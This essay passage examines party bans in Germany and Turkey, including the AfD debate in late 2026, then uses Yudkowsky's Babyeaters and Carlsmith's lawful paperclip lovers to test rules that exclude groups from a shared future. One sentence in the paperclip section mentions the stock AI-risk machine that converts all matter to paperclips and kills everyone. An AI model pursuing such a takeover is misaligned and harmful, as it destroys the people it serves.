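When the court bans a party, it dissolves the organisation and forbids anyone to set up a replacement. The party's members of parliament lose their seats, and the state can confiscate its property. Its supporters keep their citizenship and their vote, and can join another party.

A ban does not require anyone to have committed a crime. Every party recruits members, trains officials and contests elections, but these activities can justify a ban if the judges conclude that the party does them to abolish democracy.

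### The two parties that Germany banned

Former Nazis founded the Socialist Reich Party in 1949. One of its best-known speakers, Otto Ernst Remer, was an officer who had helped crush the July 1944 attempt to overthrow Hitler. The party won 11% of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony in 1951, and the Federal Constitutional Court banned it in October 1952.

The judges assessed the party's aims largely by comparing it with Hitler's. They found that former Nazis held its important posts, that orders ran from the top down, and that its ideas were much like those of the Nazis, and they inferred that it would use power in the same way. This is normally a risky way to judge a party, but Hitler's party had lost power only seven years earlier and its actions were well known.

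The case against the Communist Party was harder and took almost five years. When the government applied for a ban in November 1951, the Communists held 15 seats in the Bundestag. They lost all of them in 1953, when they won 2.2% of the vote, but the court still banned the party in August 1956.

The judges studied Marxist-Leninist doctrine at length, especially the plan for a revolution followed by a dictatorship of the proletariat. They accepted that a party may reject democracy in theory, and held that it could be banned only if it also took an actively combative and aggressive attitude towards the existing order. It did not need to have begun a particular plot, and the judges thought it irrelevant that the Communists had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future.

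The party complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which rejected the complaint in 1957. The Commission relied on an article much like Article 30 of the Universal Declaration, and reasoned that a communist dictatorship would destroy the rights the party was invoking.

### A party too weak to ban

The National Democratic Party (NPD) was Germany's main neo-Nazi party for decades after its founding in 1964. The government and both chambers of parliament applied for a ban in 2001, but the court ended the case two years later. It did so chiefly because Germany's intelligence agencies had informants among the party's senior officials, as Theil (2017) explains in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*. Judges can hardly establish a party's aims if people paid by the state have helped to run it.

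The Bundesrat applied again in 2013 to have the NPD banned, after the agencies had withdrawn their informants from the party's leadership. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017*, the Federal Constitutional Court called a party ban "the sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one" that a democracy has against an organised enemy. It found that the NPD wanted to replace democracy with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, and that the party was working systematically towards this goal. Anyone outside that people would have had few rights, even if they were German citizens, and the judges held that this violated human dignity.

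The Federal Constitutional Court still refused to ban the NPD, because the party was too weak. The court required "specific and weighty indications" that a party might succeed, a condition it called potentiality. The NPD had won 1.3% in the 2013 federal election, had fewer than 6,000 members and no longer had seats in any state parliament. A party can also meet the condition by using force or by creating an atmosphere of fear in a particular area. The judges considered Jamel, a tiny village in the north where neo-Nazis had bought most of the houses, but treated it as a special case.

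The court expressly abandoned its 1956 standard, and the Communists it banned that year might well have escaped a ban under the new one. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*, a 2018 case note by Gelijn Molier and Bastiaan Rijpkema, names the "potentiality" criterion in its subtitle as the ruling's main innovation. *Mixed Signals of Europeanization*, a German Law Journal article, traces the change to the European Court of Human Rights, which had by then set its own conditions for party bans.

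The 2017 potentiality test protects small parties that threaten nobody, but it may leave little time to stop one that grows quickly. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, 18% in 1930 and 37% in July 1932. Under this test, a German court might have had to leave them alone in 1928, and four years later it would have had to ban the country's most popular party. But the Nazis also had a private army that beat up opponents, so judges could have acted on the evidence of violence without waiting for the party to gain votes.

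### Losing public money

German parties receive public money according to their votes and donations, so after the NPD ruling Germany was still paying subsidies to a party that its highest court had found hostile to the constitution. The judges had hinted that parliament could create milder sanctions than a ban, and in 2017 parliament amended Article 21 so that the court can exclude such a party from state funding. The court must still find that the party aims to undermine or abolish the democratic order and is working towards this, but the party need not have any chance of success.

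In January 2024 the court used this power for the first time and excluded the NPD, which had renamed itself Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), for six years. By then the party was winning too few votes to qualify for direct subsidies, so it mainly lost tax privileges, such as tax relief for its donors.

Die Heimat can still campaign and run candidates. If the judges have misjudged a party, its voters can keep supporting it, and the sanction runs out unless the court renews it. But the sanction has little effect on a party that receives no subsidies or has rich supporters.

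### The AfD in December 2026

The argument over the Alternative for Germany (AfD) is about its aims rather than whether it could win power. Critics of the euro founded the party in 2013, but it now campaigns mainly against immigration. It won more than ten million votes in the 2025 federal election, or 20.8%.

On 8 December 2026 the parliament of Saxony-Anhalt elected the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund as the state's minister-president. No far-right party had headed a German state government since 1945, according to Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). The AfD had won 43.8% of the vote in September and holds 39 of the 83 seats. Siegmund received 44 votes in a secret ballot, so at least five came from members of other parties.

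The AfD is legal, and nobody has yet asked the Constitutional Court to ban it. The current litigation concerns how the domestic intelligence agencies classify the party, which affects how closely they may watch it. In May 2025 the federal agency changed its classification of the whole party from a suspected case to "confirmed right-wing extremist". The agency argued that the AfD's dominant idea of the German people as a community of descent leads the party to demean entire groups, especially migrants and Muslims.

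The AfD sued, and on 26 February 2026 the Cologne administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht Köln) ordered the agency not to use the new label until the court had decided the case. The court will begin hearing arguments on 10 March 2027, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln will im März über AfD-Einstufung verhandeln*.

The state agencies make their own classifications. Saxony-Anhalt's agency has listed the AfD's state branch as confirmed extremist since 2023. In Lower Saxony, a higher court has provisionally upheld a stricter classification of the party's branch. MiGAZIN's *AfD Niedersachsen* (2026) reports that the judges saw sufficient evidence of a racist conception of the people and of attacks on democracy and the rule of law.

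Ten of Germany's sixteen states now want a working group to examine a ban on the AfD and alternatives such as excluding the party from public funding. The Bundesrat is due to consider their motion on 18 December, and the group would report by November 2027, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen*.

Germans disagree about whether that is wise. In a May 2026 survey cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47% opposed a ban and 38% supported one. Markus Söder, the leader of Bavaria's conservatives, warned that proceedings could make the party a martyr. The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski objected that a ban would shut the AfD out of political competition without answering the party or removing the worries about migration and the economy that win it votes. But more than a thousand lawyers signed an open letter asking politicians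 to apply for a ban "before it is too late", as n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reports.

Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, and Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, want to proceed only against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, starting with four eastern state branches. German law allows the court to limit a ban to an independent part of a party. A partial ban would spare members elsewhere who reject that wing, although some members of the banned branches would presumably try to join other branches.

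Siegmund's election also lets Germans see how the AfD governs while others can still restrain it. His government has no majority of its own and must obey the federal constitution. If it refuses, the federal government can take it to court or, with the Bundesrat's consent, compel it to comply. These remedies address what a government does, and they work because the federation is stronger than any one state. They would offer much less protection against a party that controlled the federal government.

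### Refah Partisi v. Turkey

Turkey banned Refah Partisi (the Welfare Party), an Islamist party that had already led the national government. The party, led by Necmettin Erbakan, won about 22% of the vote in 1995, more than any other party, and in June 1996 Erbakan became prime minister in a coalition with a secular party. A poll in January 1997 put Refah at 38%. The army, which saw itself as the guardian of Turkey's secular state, pressed Erbakan to resign, and he resigned in June 1997. The Constitutional Court dissolved the party in January 1998.

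Refah's written programme did not call for Islamic rule, so the case depended on what its leaders had said. In 1993 Erbakan had proposed letting citizens choose their legal system according to their beliefs. Other leading members had called for sharia. In 1994 Erbakan had told his members of parliament that Refah would certainly bring in a "just order", and that the remaining question was whether the change would be peaceful or bloody. One of them later said that blood would flow if anyone tried to close Turkey's religious schools.

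Refah complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2001), a chamber of seven judges upheld the ban by four votes to three. The case then went to the Grand Chamber, whose 17 judges upheld the ban unanimously in February 2003.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003) set out three things that a court must examine before it accepts a ban:

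- whether there is plausible evidence that the danger to democracy is sufficiently imminent;
- whether the party as a whole is responsible for what its leaders and members have said and done;
- whether those words and acts together give a clear picture of a society that the party wants and that would not be democratic.

The judges thought that Refah met all three conditions. Its election results and the polls suggested that it might soon govern without a coalition partner to restrain it. Erbakan had spoken as its leader, and the party had nominated other offending speakers for election. It expelled some of them only after the prosecutor had applied to dissolve it. The judges held that separate legal systems would sort citizens by religion instead of treating them as equals, and that sharia was incompatible with democracy because its rules were fixed by God and could not change with the voters'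 wishes. They also held that a state may act before a party has taken power and begun to carry out its plans. Law and Pluralism's *Refah Partisi and Others v. Turkey* lists this as one of the ruling's main points.

### A programme that Refah never carried out

The three judges who dissented in 2001 objected that Refah had taken no steps to abolish secular democracy during its year in government. ICNL's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* notes that they considered the measures disproportionate. Much of the evidence consisted of remarks individuals had made, some several years earlier, and the party was out of office when the Turkish court dissolved it.

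Refah's year of restraint in office is evidence that it did not intend to introduce sharia, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Refah needed its secular partner's votes and the army was watching, so even a party that intended to introduce sharia would probably have waited. However, the same argument can make any party look guilty, because if restraint is treated only as patience, nothing a party does in office can clear it.

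The ruling also required judges to evaluate a vision of society. Gadirov (2020) points out that defining democracy by its content as well as its procedures requires a value judgement, and that legal pluralism is meant to respect different visions of happiness. Erbakan's proposal for several legal systems was not obviously a plan for tyranny. India has separate family laws for different religions, and Israel leaves marriage to religious courts, yet both hold competitive elections. The judges had a stronger case on the hints of violence, since a threat of bloodshed is conduct and not merely a belief about how people should live.

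### What became of the members and successors

Erbakan and a few others were barred from leading or joining a party for five years, but the European judges noted that 152 of Refah's members of parliament kept their seats. Most of them moved to a new Islamist group, the Virtue Party, which the Turkish court banned in 2001. Its members then split, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Refah's former mayor of Istanbul, helped found the more moderate Justice and Development Party (AKP). The AKP won the November 2002 election with 34% of the vote, three months before the Grand Chamber upheld the ban on Refah, and went on to govern Turkey for more than two decades.

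Supporters of the ban can argue that it taught Erdoğan's generation to drop the demand for sharia, which the AKP never introduced. But Erdoğan later jailed opponents and journalists and concentrated power in the presidency. The judges had seen religious law as a threat to democracy, but much of the later damage came from ordinary political repression.

In Germany, many former members of the banned Socialist Reich Party joined another far-right party, whose leaders helped found the NPD in 1964. The NPD won seats in several state parliaments in the 1960s and narrowly missed entering the Bundestag in 1969. No openly neo-Nazi party has ever won seats in the Bundestag, but the ban is only part of the reason. West Germans were also growing richer, and other parties were competing for the same voters.

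Communists suffered more. Prosecutors opened more than 100,000 investigations into communist activity between 1951 and 1968, and courts convicted several thousand people. Some communists who had survived Nazi camps lost their compensation because they kept working for the party. In 1968, with the government's tacit consent, communists founded a new party under a slightly different name. It never won more than a very small share of the national vote, which suggests that Germany didn't need to ban the old one.

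### Acting early or waiting for proof

The choice can be put as a comparison of expected costs. Let *p* be the chance that a party would destroy democracy if nobody stopped it, *L* the harm if it did, and *C* the harm of banning a party that would never have done so. An early ban prevents a fraction *r* of the takeovers that would otherwise happen, and waiting for proof before acting prevents a fraction *s*. Leaving aside smaller costs, an early ban is better when

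*p* × (*r* − *s*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose a takeover would be 100 times as bad as a mistaken ban, and an early ban would prevent half of all takeovers. If late action never works, judges should ban any party with more than about a 2% chance of destroying democracy. If late action would prevent 40% of takeovers, the threshold rises to about 9%. The threshold therefore depends both on how bad a takeover would be and on how much harder the party becomes to stop while judges wait.

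Hitler's Germany is the strongest evidence for acting early. Once the Nazis controlled the police, no court could have dissolved their party, and it took a world war to remove them. By then, the Nuremberg judges could only punish the surviving leaders. But German states had already banned the Nazi Party after Hitler's failed coup in 1923, and he refounded it in February 1925 after Bavaria lifted its ban. An early ban prevents little if the authorities don't maintain it, or if the party's members regroup as Refah's members did.

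A low threshold also produces many mistakes. If judges dissolved every party with a 2% chance of destroying democracy, they would on average dissolve 49 harmless parties for every dangerous one. Turkey's prosecutor applied to dissolve the United Communist Party in June 1990, ten days after its founding, when it had had little time to act. He relied on its name and on what its programme said about the Kurds. The Turkish court agreed, and in 1998 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously ruled that the ban had violated the party's freedom of association.

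The people who estimate the danger also have motives that aren't neutral. A governing party gains seats when a rival disappears, and in Turkey the generals were themselves in conflict with Refah. Germany reduces this problem by letting politicians apply for a ban but leaving the decision to judges, who need a two-thirds majority. This safeguard is slow, however. The Communist case lasted almost five years and the second NPD case more than three, while the Nazis rose from 2.6% to 37% of the vote in little more than four.

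Cutting a party's funding lowers *C*, so judges can reasonably do it on weaker evidence than a ban requires. But a penalty mild enough to risk on a harmless party may not stop a dangerous one. In 2008, six of the eleven judges on Turkey's Constitutional Court voted to dissolve the AKP for undermining secularism, one vote short of the seven they needed. The court instead took away half of the party's state funding for the year, and the AKP won the next election with almost 50% of the vote.

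## The Babyeaters, a fictional species whose highest good is a forbidden act

Refah's former members could found a party that didn't demand sharia, and the Mormon church could continue without plural marriage, because both still had many other goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) imagines a species for which that isn't true. The Babyeaters are peaceful and artistic, but their idea of goodness is eating their own children, which makes them a severe test for a conduct rule. Yudkowsky wrote the novella partly to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true.

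### Three species meet

A human research ship visits an exploded star and finds an alien ship that has come for the same reason. The aliens send a huge archive of their texts and recordings, and after seeing it the crew start calling the aliens the Babyeaters. In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the ship's psychologist works out how they evolved. Their ancestors spawned hundreds of young at a time, as fish do, and kept them in communal pens. No tribe could feed them all, so tribes that ate most of the young raised healthier survivors. They treated any parent who hid a child as a traitor. Honour, friendship and loyalty later grew out of the same instincts. The Babyeater word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and "wrong" has the same symbol as "mercy".

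The victims are more like ten-year-olds than babies. They talk, play, run from their parents, and protest as the adults swallow them. The ship's engineer finds that a swallowed child's brain resists digestion and probably keeps suffering for about a month. Roughly one child in a hundred survives. The parents love the children they eat, and the species considers overcoming that love the noblest thing anyone can do.

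In other respects the Babyeaters would make good neighbours. They execute individual heretics, but they have been at peace for centuries, and they don't fire on the human ship even after learning that humans let their children live. The novelist Peter Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, calls their civilisation "undeniably moral".

Then a third ship arrives, carrying a species the humans call the Superhappies. They are far more advanced than the other two species. They have abolished pain among themselves and feel the suffering of others as their own. They are horrified by the Babyeaters, and also by humans, who let children feel pain.

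### The compromise and the two endings

The Superhappies propose that all three species change their values and compensate one another for what they give up. The Babyeaters would eat their young before the infants became conscious. Humans and Superhappies would also bear extra infants and eat most of them before that stage. Humans and Babyeaters would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Superhappies would learn to enjoy more complicated pleasures, make art that humans like and acquire a sense of humour.

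Akon, who commands the human ship, says he is inclined to accept. The Babyeaters have already turned the Superhappies down. The Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship and leave to transform the rest of the species by force, which they expect to take a few weeks.

Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending", humanity is the next species to be changed. A quarter of the ship's crew have killed themselves rather than accept this, and many parents on Earth have killed their children and themselves. Akon, frightened and in tears, boards a Superhappy ship.

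In the "True Ending", the officer responsible for the crew's sanity knocks Akon out, because Akon is honest and would keep his word. The crew fly back to Huygens, a human colony, give its people less than four hours' warning, and blow up its star. This closes the route to Earth and kills about fifteen billion people, but the rest of humanity stays as it is. The crew could have closed the route and killed only themselves by destroying the star where the three ships met, but that would also have cut the Superhappies off from the Babyeater children, who would have gone on dying. In both endings the Superhappies remain free to end the baby-eating.

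### Why reinterpretation can't help

Real groups have adapted their doctrines to bans, as the Mormon church did through a new revelation. But a Babyeater reformer would have to argue that eating children isn't good, which is close to a contradiction in their language.

The Babyeaters offer reasons for eating their children, though refuting those reasons would presumably change nothing. They send the humans a carefully composed appeal to eat their own young too, on the grounds that culling makes a species evolve faster. But the Babyeaters were eating their children millions of years before they had heard of evolution, and they have never tried breeding thousands per couple to speed evolution up further.

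The Babyeaters' custom began as a way to avoid starvation. Once they had the technology, they could have altered themselves so that each parent bore only one child, but they chose to keep the custom even though it no longer served its original purpose.

The Babyeaters' morality isn't completely rigid. They used to exterminate any group that disagreed with them, until they got the idea from science that many people could make a reasonable mistake. They then changed whom they punished, but they kept eating babies. The story shows that a conduct rule would have great trouble with a value system so completely tied to one act. It doesn't show that any real value system is like that, since Yudkowsky designed the species this way.

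### How one ban admits one group and excludes another

Suppose, for illustration, that a settlement bans the killing of children and offers each of two groups 10% of all resources. Assume that the value a group gets is proportional to the resources it controls. A group that refuses expects 2% of the most value it could get, perhaps because it has a one-in-fifty chance of winning a war and taking all the resources.

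The groups differ only in their remaining value, or how much of what they want the ban leaves them.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share offered | 10% | 10% |
| Remaining value | 90% | 5% |
| Value of accepting | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| Value of refusing | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Smallest share worth accepting | about 2.2% | 40% |

The value of accepting is the share multiplied by the remaining value. The first group does more than four times as well by accepting as by fighting. This result fits *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013), which argues that rivals may gain in expectation by compromising instead of competing for everything. The second group would do four times as well by refusing. The smallest share it would accept is the value of refusing, 0.02, divided by the remaining value, 0.05, or 40%. Three groups like it would together need 120% of all resources.

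The same rule applies to both groups, and nobody has asked either group what it believes, but in effect the rule admits one and excludes the other. With a 10% share, the dividing line is a remaining value of 20%.

That line also depends on power. If the second group's chance of winning a war fell from 2% to 0.4%, refusing would be worth 0.004 and the group would accept the original offer. But it would be accepting because it was weak, and it would have a reason to break the agreement if it grew stronger.

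### Children who feel nothing

The most promising solution is to keep the ritual without making anyone suffer. Under the Superhappies' plan, the young would still run, scream and make simple spoken objections, but they would not become self-aware until after the hunt. This would place a moderate burden on everyone else, who would have to tolerate a spectacle that looks exactly like a massacre and would need a reliable way to check that the young felt nothing.

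The Babyeaters might object that this isn't a sacrifice. A reader in *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, a later discussion of the story, points out that the Babyeaters want to feel the pain of eating children they love. If they regarded the new young as clever puppets, eating them would be as meaningless as giving away counterfeit money.

But it isn't clear that they value the child's suffering. Their literature is about the parent's loss, and a parent can love an infant that is not yet self-aware. If they value the parent's grief instead, a substitute might preserve much of what matters to them.

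A substitute for the forbidden act wouldn't have to keep all of the act's value. In the numerical example, the second group would accept a 10% share once its remaining value passed 20%. The forbidden act accounts for 95% of what the group wants, so a substitute worth about a sixth as much as the act would be enough. The Babyeaters refuse in the story, but the package they refuse would also abolish pain, and perhaps grief with it, and nobody offers them the substitute alone.

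### Changing what the species wants

Someone could instead make the Babyeaters stop wanting to eat children. They could then live under the ban with almost nothing to regret, so their remaining value would be close to 100%. But by their current values, this change is worse than the ban. A human parent would hardly agree to take a drug that ended all love for their children, even if they were guaranteed to feel fine about it later.

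The psychologist warns that half-measures would be cruel. If someone changed only the Babyeaters' bodies, so that they bore one child at a time, they would grow up hating themselves for being unable to do good. If someone persuaded them that they had always been wrong, they would hunt one another down, because they have no concept of forgiveness.

The crew's best suggestion is to alter the surviving children, who don't yet have the adult desire. This overrides fewer existing wishes, though the parents would lose every successor who shared their values.

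Requiring the Babyeaters to change their values before they receive a share goes further than excluding them. Exclusion denies them a share but leaves them as they are. Under this requirement, the share goes to people with the same ancestors but different aims, and Babyeater values still get nothing. The requirement also demands more than a forced recantation, which human rights law forbids, because someone who recants under pressure can go on believing in private.

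The Superhappies' offer is fairer than most, since they would change too. But a reader commenting on *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter that contains the offer, wonders what would happen if the Superhappies kept meeting species that all pulled their values in the same direction. After enough such bargains, little might remain of what they originally cared about.

### Payment in other goods

Forethought thinks a mostly great future is most likely to come from partial agreement about ethics combined with trade or compromise. *Moral trade*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of how such a trade could work. Greg cares more about animals and Paul cares more about poverty, so Paul could become a vegetarian in return for Greg's donations to an anti-poverty charity, and both would think the world had improved.

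It is hard to find anything to offer the Babyeaters. They would most like other species to eat their own conscious children, but the settlement forbids anyone to do that. The Superhappies offer the nearest legal equivalent by promising that all three species will eat infants that aren't yet conscious. This offer has the same weakness as the substitute, and it imposes a revolting custom on humans. Another commenter calls the whole deal "preposterously one-sided" because Superhappy art and jokes are worth almost nothing to the other two species.

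A Babyeater parent who took payment for sparing a child would also be doing wrong for money, by Babyeater standards.

The remaining possibility is to offer a larger share. The second group in the example would settle for 40%, but everyone else would then have to give up resources to the group with the most harmful aims. This would also encourage deception, since a group with a remaining value of 90% could quadruple its share by convincing the negotiators that it cared about little except a forbidden act.

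More resources might not even help the Babyeaters. They have never bred extra children to eat more of them, so they may care about every parent making the sacrifice rather than about the total number of sacrifices. If so, what they value wouldn't grow in proportion to their resources, and two galaxies would be worth little more to them than one.

### Stopping them by force

Some of the crew want to destroy the alien ship, raise an army and rescue the children. The officer responsible for the crew's sanity won't let them declare a crusade without saying how it would end, and tells them to keep thinking. In *The Super Happy People*, Akon tells the Superhappies that humans can't accept either leaving the Babyeaters alone or exterminating them, and that the children are "unwilling victims" but, if rescued, would grow up wanting to eat children of their own.

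If one child in a hundred survives now, saving every child would make the population grow about a hundredfold each generation, or a millionfold in three. No share of the universe could support that for long, so the rescuers would have to limit births as well. They would then have to police every family forever, because parents would think it their duty to evade the rules.

Given their values, the Babyeaters could never accept this. But the children don't accept the present arrangement either, and their refusal should count for more, because they are the ones who die. Carlsmith, who generally wants people with different values to leave each other's territory alone, agrees that preventing this kind of harm can justify crossing a boundary.

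Protecting the children is still very different from remaking the species. A guard who takes a child from its parents leaves them free to believe that they have been wronged. If force is necessary, it should go no further than that, and the guards should offer the victimless substitute to any parent who wants it.

### Whether this is still toleration

Under such a ban, the Babyeaters could keep their planets, their science and their literature. They could teach that eating children is the highest good, and nobody would make them recant. The ban would also apply to a human who ate a child, so it wouldn't single out the Babyeaters the way Hialeah's ordinances singled out Santería.

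The Babyeaters would probably not feel tolerated. If humans were offered a galaxy on condition that nobody in it ever showed kindness to anyone, most would regard the offer as an insult, even if they were free to praise kindness in poems and sermons. A rule that leaves the Babyeaters 5% of what they care about likewise tolerates them as people but suppresses nearly everything they live for. It seems more honest to call such a rule exclusionary in effect than to call it neutral.

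It may still be justified, because nobody is owed a share large enough to satisfy an aim that needs victims. A fair share consists of matter, energy and space, and doesn't include children. John Rawls argued similarly that people who enjoy seeing others with less liberty have no claim to that enjoyment. On this view, the second group can't complain that 10% is worth only 0.005 to it, since nobody had the right to give it the missing value.

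This answers a complaint about fairness, but it doesn't make the group safer to live beside. The group still expects to do better by fighting, so the others need enough strength to stop it.

The argument also depends on who counts as a victim. The Superhappies apply it to humans, whose doctors only partly numb a child's broken finger. When humans talk about the value of pain, the Superhappies reply that a hurt child has no such theory and just wants the pain to stop. A short list of forbidden acts could ban killing children and subjecting them to weeks of agony while leaving broken fingers to parents and doctors, but the Superhappies would think that list far too short.

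## A law-abiding group that would fill the galaxies with paperclips

A ban on killing children leaves the Babyeaters almost nothing they value, because their highest good requires victims. Other groups could obey every rule on the list without giving up anything they value, and still use their share for something everyone else considers worthless. The stock example in writing about AI risk is a machine that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips and, in most versions, kills everyone in the process. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith instead imagines human paperclip lovers who kill no one, so the only remaining objection is to what they want.

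### Neighbours who like paperclips

The thought experiment begins in a liberal society much like today's, with one extra group that appeared in the 1960s. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and they mainly want to use their money to make paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens and garages, and the richer ones own whole warehouses. A liberal would leave them alone, along with the people in this society who collect stamps, listen to noise music or watch trashy television drunk.

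The group then becomes powerful, because its members are smarter, more productive and better organised than almost everyone else. All their deals are honest and benefit both sides, and the rest of society grows richer and healthier because of the group. Analysts predict that within a few decades it will have more power than all other groups combined. Most of the future's resources will become paperclips, but Carlsmith stipulates that the group will go on respecting the law, that its paperclip piles will contain no slaves and no suffering, and that everyone else will keep secure property that is enormous by today's standards.

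A lawful takeover of this kind is possible in principle. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that some values could come to dominate without persuasion or force, because the people who hold them save more or have more children. People who care nothing for paperclips could also use galaxies in ways that others find pointless. The same essay mentions people who might want more and more shrines to their own image, or to own galaxies as collector's items.

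A reader who replied to Carlsmith complained that paperclips are a loaded example. People who dislike death metal can still admire the skill in it, and the reader expected that others would find some beauty in anything an intelligent being loved. That may be true of many strange values, but we can't safely assume it of all of them. For example, if a group built ten billion shrines to the same man, the last one would have little to offer anybody else.

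### Boundaries and other people's gardens

People object to the murderous paperclip machine because it kills them and takes their property, and because it determines what the future contains according to its own values. The human group does only the second. Law and ordinary morality have strong rules against killing, theft and overthrowing the government, and they allow victims to defend themselves with force that would otherwise be wrong. They place far fewer limits on someone who acquires land honestly and uses it for something silly.

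Carlsmith explains the difference in terms of boundaries, which divide the world into areas that different people control. Property is the clearest example, but a person's body is another. Many rights protect these boundaries, for instance by requiring the owner's consent before anyone takes their things. Someone who objects to a neighbour's stacks of paperclips has a meddling preference, since the neighbour has crossed no boundary.

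Many moral theories give their followers reasons to meddle, because they rank whole worlds, including everyone's private life. A utilitarian who wants the greatest possible sum of happiness has a complaint against someone who watches trashy television but would enjoy Mozart more. Liberal societies mostly ignore such complaints, which allows people who disagree about the good life to live next door to each other.

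Private space has limits, though, and parents may not torture their child even in their own living room. Carlsmith would also stop sadists who want to use their land for torture chambers and people who insist on owning slaves who suffer, and he would protect digital minds on a home computer in the same way. Outsiders here cross one person's boundary to protect the victim's. That justification doesn't apply to the paperclip group, because making paperclips on their own land has no victims.

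He admits that these limits are not neutral. A sadist could correctly say that people who dislike torture drew the line. Liberals also disagree about where to draw it. One commenter observed that sexual abuse and compulsory schooling both override what a child wants, so people have to distinguish them by the harm they do, and what counts as harm is also politically disputed.

### A waste that wrongs nobody

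Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a "catastrophic waste of potential", even if everyone's basic rights were secure. He cites an estimate that about twenty billion galaxies are at stake. But he denies that the paperclip group would be committing aggression. Distant galaxies don't belong to anyone yet, so the group wouldn't be stealing them. He compares the contest to two countries racing to settle an uninhabited territory.

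People who prefer joy and love to paperclips may compete with the paperclip lovers for the galaxies, but even if they are losing, they may not attack them as they could attack an invader. Carlsmith applies the same standard to a whole foreign civilisation. He thinks a human who woke up among peaceful aliens who devoted everything to paperclips, with little suffering or happiness, should probably leave them mostly alone, and perhaps move to another planet.

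An exclusion rule would have prevented the waste by denying the paperclip group a share at the start. The other parties would have kept the galaxies for things they care about, without fighting. This is a stronger argument for exclusion than any based on fear, because the others know exactly what the group will do with its share and that the result will be worthless to them.

But the argument has no natural stopping point. Someone who cares only about bliss would think a galaxy of austere scholars was mostly wasted, and the scholars might think the same of a galaxy of bliss.

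In a reply to Carlsmith, Wei Dai gave a more cautious version, arguing that humanity should hold on to its resources until it understands morality better. People can always give galaxies to AIs with different values later, but they can't undo the gift if it turns out to be a moral catastrophe. Carlsmith answered that a small team in control of the first superintelligence could use the same argument to keep everything for itself and postpone sharing with the rest of humanity. Wei Dai replied that other people would not trust such a team and would fight it. He also distinguished taking away power that people already have from giving AIs power they never had.

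The last point helps the paperclip group, because it earned what it owns. Wei Dai's argument works better for galaxies that nobody has claimed. The parties could leave some of these undivided for a long time to keep their options open without judging anyone's values.

### What trade could save

The paperclip group doesn't have to use all its resources for paperclips if others can offer it something better. In Forethought's example of the Milky Way, people with ordinary tastes keep their home galaxy while total utilitarians take the rest. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, similarly describes environmentalists controlling the Earth while utilitarians spread to distant galaxies. Each side gives up something it barely wants. If the paperclip lovers cared mostly about paperclips they could visit, they might trade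 away their distant galaxies for little in return.

Groups could also trade because they differ in patience, or in their willingness to accept a distant galaxy that might contain aliens. Forethought mostly imagines this bargaining happening before anyone has settled much of space, so the parties would trade claims and options on galaxies that nobody has reached.

Sometimes two groups don't need to divide the resources. Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even when the best use on one view is mostly worthless on the other. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could build a single society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. A hybrid for the paperclip group might be a happy civilisation of digital minds whose computers are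 made of paperclips, provided the group didn't mind its paperclips doing calculations.

A simple calculation shows how good a hybrid has to be. Suppose the paperclip group owns 90% of all resources and a group that values happy minds owns 10%. Both value resources linearly, meaning twice as many galaxies are twice as good. Without trade, the paperclip group achieves 90% of its best possible outcome and the happy-minds group achieves 10% of its own. The table shows the most the happy-minds group could gain from a hybrid without leaving the paperclip group worse off.

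| Value of the hybrid to each group, compared with its own best use | Paperclip group gets | Most the other group can get |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | about 95% |
| 80% | 90% | 40% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

In the middle row, the groups turn half of all resources into the hybrid and half into ordinary paperclips. The paperclip group gets 50% from the ordinary paperclips and 40% from the hybrid, for the same 90% total as before, while the other group's value rises from 10% to 40%. The bottom row shows no gain. With linear values, a hybrid helps only if the two percentages add up to more than 100.

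Forethought doubts that groups with linear values would often find such a hybrid. If each view has one very specific best use for matter, almost any compromise will be poor by both standards. For example, the most efficient computer for running happy minds is unlikely to resemble a pile of paperclips. Having similar values doesn't necessarily help. Two people who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, because an act of worship devoted only to one god can't also honour the other.

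Even an almost perfect hybrid has limited benefits when the partners start out equal. Two groups with one galaxy each can at most double what they get, as Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out. A hundredfold gain would require one arrangement that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems. A small minority can more than double what it gets, as the table shows, but it has to find something that a much richer partner wants.

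Wealth makes this harder. Once people have enough food and shelter, their remaining wishes are more likely to be ones that each extra galaxy would satisfy a little further. The abundance that makes people willing to sign a settlement could therefore leave them with less to trade afterwards. Tomasik describes an even less cooperative type of agent, for whom value grows with the square of resources. Half the universe would give such an agent only a quarter of the value of the whole, so it would prefer a 50% chance of winning everything to half for certain. He thinks such agents are rare.

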